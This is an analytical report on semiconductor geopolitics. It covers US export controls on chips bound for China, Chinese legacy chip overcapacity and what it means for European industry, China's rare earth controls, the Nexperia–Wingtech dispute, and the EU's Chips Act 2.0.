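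Chinese AI developers could previously rent advanced US chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, those data centres need a licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to reach China. A few days later, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls the new rules the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes, but thinks significant ones remain.

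Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. This will probably bring SMIC more orders for advanced chips, which it already struggles to fill.

Goujon and Reynolds estimate how the gap could develop under two US policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

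| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves China further behind in every column, but critics of the controls expect it to make Chinese production grow faster. If production does grow quickly under strict enforcement but slowly otherwise, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement only gives the United States a larger lead in the years before. If production grows at the same pace either way, as Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests, strict enforcement still leaves China further behind in 2030. Goujon and Reynolds expect a muddled policy between the two.

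The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops. Some supporters of strict controls, including the US AI company Anthropic, believe that AI systems may soon build their own successors, which could give whoever is ahead then a decisive advantage. In that case the 2027 column matters most. Huang expects more gradual progress, which would make 2030 and the growth of China's own industry more important. Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former US official, rejects this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and sees signs that the controls are working.

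CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that US export controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. It reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

### Did the controls strengthen China in legacy chips?

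Little of this evidence tests Gunter's narrower claim, which is about factories for older chips. But analysts cited by Fortune (2024) think that Chinese manufacturers turned to older chips when they could not get the tools for advanced ones, and that China's strength in older chips is largely a by-product of other policies. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* identified chips that remained beyond the reach of US controls and might therefore attract Chinese chipmakers and state money, including power semiconductors and microcontrollers. The European Parliament study found disproportionate Chinese expansion in microcontrollers and in one kind of power chip.

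The timing fits less well. By Rhodium's estimate, China's share of world legacy capacity nearly doubled between 2015 and 2023. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build, so companies must have planned most of that growth before October 2022, partly with Big Fund money. In their MERICS comment, Goreichy and Gunter write that the wider industrial push intensified during the trade and technology war that began under Trump's first presidency. The controls were not the main cause of this trend, though they may have added to it, which is all Gunter and colleagues claim when they write "further strengthened".

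China has kept investing in advanced chips as well as legacy ones. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that China is investing more in advanced chips because of the controls, and Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* lists breakthroughs at 7–10 and even 3–5 nanometres among the targets for 2026–2030.

The best evidence for Gunter's claim is a warning that four major Chinese industry associations issued in December 2024, after Washington announced new controls. They called US chips "unsafe and unreliable" and urged their members to be careful about buying them. The warning applied to US chips in general, including older types that Chinese companies could still buy freely. Controls on advanced chips can therefore renew the fears that followed the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, and bring orders to Chinese factories that make older chips too.

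## What Chinese chip policy means for European industry

Gunter and colleagues expect Chinese chip overproduction to affect Europe mainly through lower world prices and imported goods that contain Chinese chips, and less through direct chip imports. Legacy chip prices have risen in 2026, so world prices are not currently hurting European chipmakers. However, imports of finished goods are growing fast. According to the Centre for European Reform's *China shock 2.0*, China was exporting cars at a rate of 10 million a year in late 2025, a level analysts had not expected until the end of the decade.

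### One chip in an imported car

An EU tariff on Chinese chips would not apply to chips imported inside cars. Suppose a Chinese factory makes a microcontroller that raises and lowers a car window. Subsidies let the factory sell it for 70 cents, while a similar European chip costs USD 1. That 30% discount is the largest that one industry executive has estimated. A Chinese supplier builds the chip into a door, a Chinese carmaker fits the door, and the car goes by ship to Belgium, where customs officers charge duty on the car but not separately on the chip.

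The saving is small even for the whole car. If a car's legacy chips would cost USD 1,000 at European prices, a 30 percent discount saves USD 300, or 1.2 percent of the price of a USD 25,000 car. Chinese carmakers get much more help from cheap loans, cheap land and subsidised batteries, so cheap chips are not the main reason their cars undercut European ones.

European chipmakers can lose more than the Chinese carmaker saves. If the buyer would otherwise have chosen a European car with European chips, the chipmakers lose USD 1,000 in sales. The European carmaker that lost the customer may also press its remaining suppliers for lower prices. Gunter and Huotari call this wider process a "price vortex", in which European firms may keep their market share but must sell at distorted prices, so they earn and invest less.

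Gunter and Huotari cite job losses to support their warning. Volkswagen, Audi, Ford and Daimler Truck had cut 90,000 jobs in a year, and the car suppliers Bosch, Continental, Schaeffler and ZF another 25,000. Gunter and Huotari acknowledge that China is not the only cause and do not estimate how much of the loss it accounts for.

### Losing customers in China

Many European chipmakers sell a significant share of their chips to China, but this business is under pressure. Chinese firms now control 90 percent of the country's electric car market, so the European carmakers that have long bought European chips sell fewer cars there. The Chinese government is also pushing the new market leaders to buy domestic chips.

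Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter see legacy chips becoming another field in which Beijing courts foreign suppliers only until Chinese rivals are good enough. They compare Beijing's treatment of foreign companies to the sections of an aircraft. The suppliers start in "business class", where Beijing offers them land, tax breaks, full foreign ownership and help in patent disputes, and later go straight to the "cargo hold". They skip "economy class", which is for less strategic businesses, such as consumer goods, that get fewer favours but can usually stay because they bring jobs and taxes.

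Their June 2025 report covers what European companies gain and risk by doing research in China. It draws on three years of surveys and interviews, and on a conference in Berlin in December 2024. The main gains are speed and access to technology that Europe lacks. Companies can develop products faster because suppliers, contract researchers and customers are close together. European carmakers in particular hope to catch up in electric drives and in-car software. The report cites a survey by Asia Growth Partners in which 61 percent of companies were investing more in innovation in China and 24 percent were investing less. The survey presumably covered firms already active there, so it does not measure how many others had stayed away.

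The main risk is that knowledge passes to Chinese competitors and the company loses sales, first in China and later elsewhere. Even helping a Chinese supplier meet international quality standards transfers some technology. In the same survey, 95 percent of companies felt high pressure from local rivals on price, but only 11 percent on quality. European firms can retreat to high-end products, but Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter doubt that those sales would pay for the research that keeps the firms ahead.

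Many companies protect themselves by giving their Chinese business separate staff, suppliers and data systems, so that it can survive a political rupture. But fewer parts and ideas then flow between Europe and China, and European officials have begun to ask what their citizens gain from such investments.

Chip companies are more cautious than carmakers. Many prefer to export to China and keep their core technology at home, partly for fear of theft and partly because they expect more US restrictions. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter think the chip companies are right to hold back, and point out that the European telecoms equipment makers that China pushed out had moved more of their research and technology there. The comparison gives their view some support, but Beijing wanted its own telecoms industry and might have pushed those companies out anyway. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter also complain that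 European governments give chip companies too little support, even though these companies lose sales by being cautious and their caution contributes to Europe's security.

### Three classes of import

In the overcapacity report, Gunter and colleagues divide China's exports to the EU into three classes so that governments can focus on those that do the most harm.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | Share of China's exports to the EU |
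|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Goods that Europe neither makes nor wants to make, with little security risk | Most consumer goods and electronics | The bulk |
| Competition distortions | Goods at prices that European firms cannot profitably match | Electric cars, chemicals, some medical devices | A modest minority |
| Security threats | Essential goods that Europe might lose the ability to make | Green energy equipment, steel, aluminium | A small but growing minority |

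Legacy chips fit both the second and third classes. European companies are among the leaders in these chips, so subsidised competition threatens an established business. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also showed how much carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on a steady supply of them.

The classes are a sensible way to set priorities, but some goods in the benign class also contain chips. A Chinese television may threaten no European television maker, yet its chips can replace European ones. If the EU extended protection to everything that contains a subsidised chip, much of the benign class would no longer count as benign.

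### What Gunter advises, and what it would cost

Gunter and colleagues want the EU to support its own chipmakers and protect them from subsidised Chinese chips, including those inside other goods.

Support is the easier part politically, because taxpayers bear the cost and chip buyers do not pay more. Gunter and Huotari want companies to compete for the money, with strict time limits and regular reviews. Without these conditions, Europe could end up paying to keep unprofitable factories open, as Chinese provinces do.

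Protection is harder, because a tariff on chips alone would hurt European carmakers. In the example, they would pay up to USD 300 more per car while their Chinese rivals kept using cheap chips. Gunter and colleagues therefore want protection to cover finished goods as well. That would make competition fairer inside the EU but would not help a European carmaker in Brazil or Thailand, where its rivals would still have cheaper chips. Gunter and Huotari consider such countries an important battleground.

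It would also be difficult to administer. A car contains many chips, often bought by suppliers several steps away from the carmaker, and customs officers cannot easily check where each one came from. Anti-subsidy duties on the whole car are more practical. When the European Commission investigated Chinese electric cars, it also looked at subsidies for batteries and raw materials, and it could do the same for chips. But in the example this would add only about 1 percentage point to the duty, which is unlikely to win back many orders for European chipmakers.

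A carmaker could also avoid the duty by assembling cars in Europe from Chinese parts. Gunter and colleagues suggest that governments approve such plants only if they use local suppliers. For electrolyzers, they propose quotas that reserve a minority of demand for local producers. Such quotas might suit chips better than a tariff. If a European carmaker had to buy 30 percent of its legacy chips in Europe, the extra cost in the example would be at most USD 90 per car.

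Gunter and colleagues would prefer the EU to act together with other countries, because a larger coalition would give its companies a bigger market free of distortions and make it harder for Beijing to punish any one member. But they consider such cooperation rare and slow, so they advise the EU to act alone first and build several overlapping coalitions later. The EU would then face retaliation, though, before it had partners to share the burden.

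Member states also disagree on how to respond. In *Shockwaves Made in China*, Gunter and Huotari describe France as keen on state support, Germany as wary of confrontation and many others as more interested in Chinese investment. The paper sets out three options for Europe: stay open and risk losing industries, shield itself and risk a trade conflict, or balance the two and risk half-measures. Gunter and Huotari appear to favour balance, though they think half-measures are likely.

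The overcapacity report's last recommendation is to restrict both Chinese participation in some EU research programmes and outflows of technology and investment in critical fields. This is meant mainly for emerging technologies and comes too late for most legacy chips, which China already makes in huge numbers. Carmakers might suffer much of the harm, because they need Chinese partners to catch up. China could also respond by tightening its own limits on technology exports.

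### China's own export controls

Beijing has already shown how it could retaliate. In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors and weapons. European car suppliers reported in June that production lines were shutting down. In September, Arcesati and Gunter wrote in *China's multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk* that supplies had improved but that Beijing seemed to license only what factories needed at the time. Companies could not build up stocks, so they still depended on the next licence.

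Arcesati and Gunter argue that private companies will not solve this problem. A new mine or refinery outside China needs a large investment, and Beijing can ruin it by temporarily loosening export licences and letting cheap exports push down the price, which preserves the dependence on China. They suggest subsidies, a required share of non-Chinese supply, or guaranteed government purchases at a fixed price, all of which would cost taxpayers or buyers money.

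On 9 October 2025, Beijing announced much wider rules, covering foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and materials for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. Chinese citizens would need permission to work on rare earths abroad. In MERICS's *What you now need to know about China's expansion of REE export controls*, an interview with Altynay Junusova and Gunter, Gunter said China was copying US methods and that Europe would suffer collateral damage. Gunter wanted the EU to deter such measures by threatening export controls of its own or restricting access to its market. Junusova doubted that Beijing yet had a way to enforce the rules abroad.

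Gunter also warned, in MERICS's *Rare-earths export controls + Nexperia + Fourth Plenum*, that companies should not expect Beijing to negotiate the rules away. Within weeks, China agreed with the United States to suspend the October rules for a year. Gunter was too pessimistic about those rules, at least in the short term, but the April licensing system stayed in place.

### The Nexperia dispute

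Europe had a similar problem with chips that same month. Nexperia, a Dutch company that grew out of Philips's semiconductor business, makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, which almost every car needs. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024, and new US rules in September 2025 threatened to cut Nexperia off from American technology too. At the end of that month, the Dutch government used a Cold War law, the Goods Availability Act, for the first time. This gave it the power to block Nexperia's decisions without taking ownership of the company. According to MERICS, the government feared losing access to critical chips, and Wingtech's owner, Zhang Xuezheng, was preparing to move more production to China. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang as a director of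 Nexperia and placed almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

Beijing responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese unit. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts them up and packages the chips. The ban therefore kept chips made from Hamburg wafers from leaving China. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

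Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the Dutch court's measures stayed in force. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May 2026 for CNY 8 billion (about USD 1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. The Dongguan court later froze CNY 2.1 billion of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia said the freeze did not affect daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

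In early November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for USD 2 billion. It accuses them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). A week later, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to EUR 300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). More than a year after the Dutch government stepped in, the two sides are still disputing control of the company.

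Europe had the wafer factories but depended on China for one later production step. Overcapacity and unfair prices did not cause the shortage, so tariffs on cheap Chinese chips would not have helped. Spare stocks, second suppliers and packaging plants outside China might have. This supports Rühlig's 2024 argument that dependence is a greater danger to Europe than a glut. Low prices still matter in the longer run, because they can drive out the alternative suppliers that a company needs in a crisis.

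Junusova's lesson for Beijing is also that owning most of a foreign company no longer guarantees control of it. But the Dutch intervention set off the disruption it was partly meant to prevent. A European government considering such a step again would be wise to check first where the company packages its chips.

### What the EU has done

The EU's first Chips Act, adopted in 2023, was meant to help raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. The share is still below 10 percent, and European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) calls the results mixed. The act concentrated too much on very large factories and too little on design, packaging and demand from industry. (The figure of less than 10 percent counts only the revenue of companies based in the EU, so it leaves out foreign-owned factories in Europe.)

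In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), which cites the Nexperia case and describes making legacy, or "mainstream", chips in Europe as indispensable. It would let governments support new kinds of packaging and assembly plants as well as chip factories. Companies could share supply-chain information on a common platform, and the Commission intends to produce a crisis plan by mid-2027. These measures address problems like the Nexperia case more directly than they address subsidised competition.

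The proposal would also let public authorities consider security of supply as well as price when they buy chip-containing equipment for critical infrastructure. This should help European producers only a little, because private companies such as carmakers buy most legacy chips. The Commission's highest priority is a factory for advanced chips, including AI chips. The factory might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

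Science|Business reports that the Commission has not announced a budget for Chips Act 2.0, and quotes Pierre Chastanet, the official in charge of microelectronics, as saying that "money will be scarcer". European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) finds that the Commission's impact assessment sets no operational objectives, which will make it harder to judge whether the act works. The Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal.

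Other measures come closer to the protection that Gunter recommends. In May 2026, the Parliament approved stricter screening of foreign investment in sensitive sectors, including semiconductors, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Braces for China Shock 2.0*. The screening could block future purchases like Wingtech's but could not reverse past ones. The proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would require minimum European content in public purchases and major investments, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures if it passes. Even then, private buyers in Europe could still choose imported Chinese cars, however many subsidised chips they contain.
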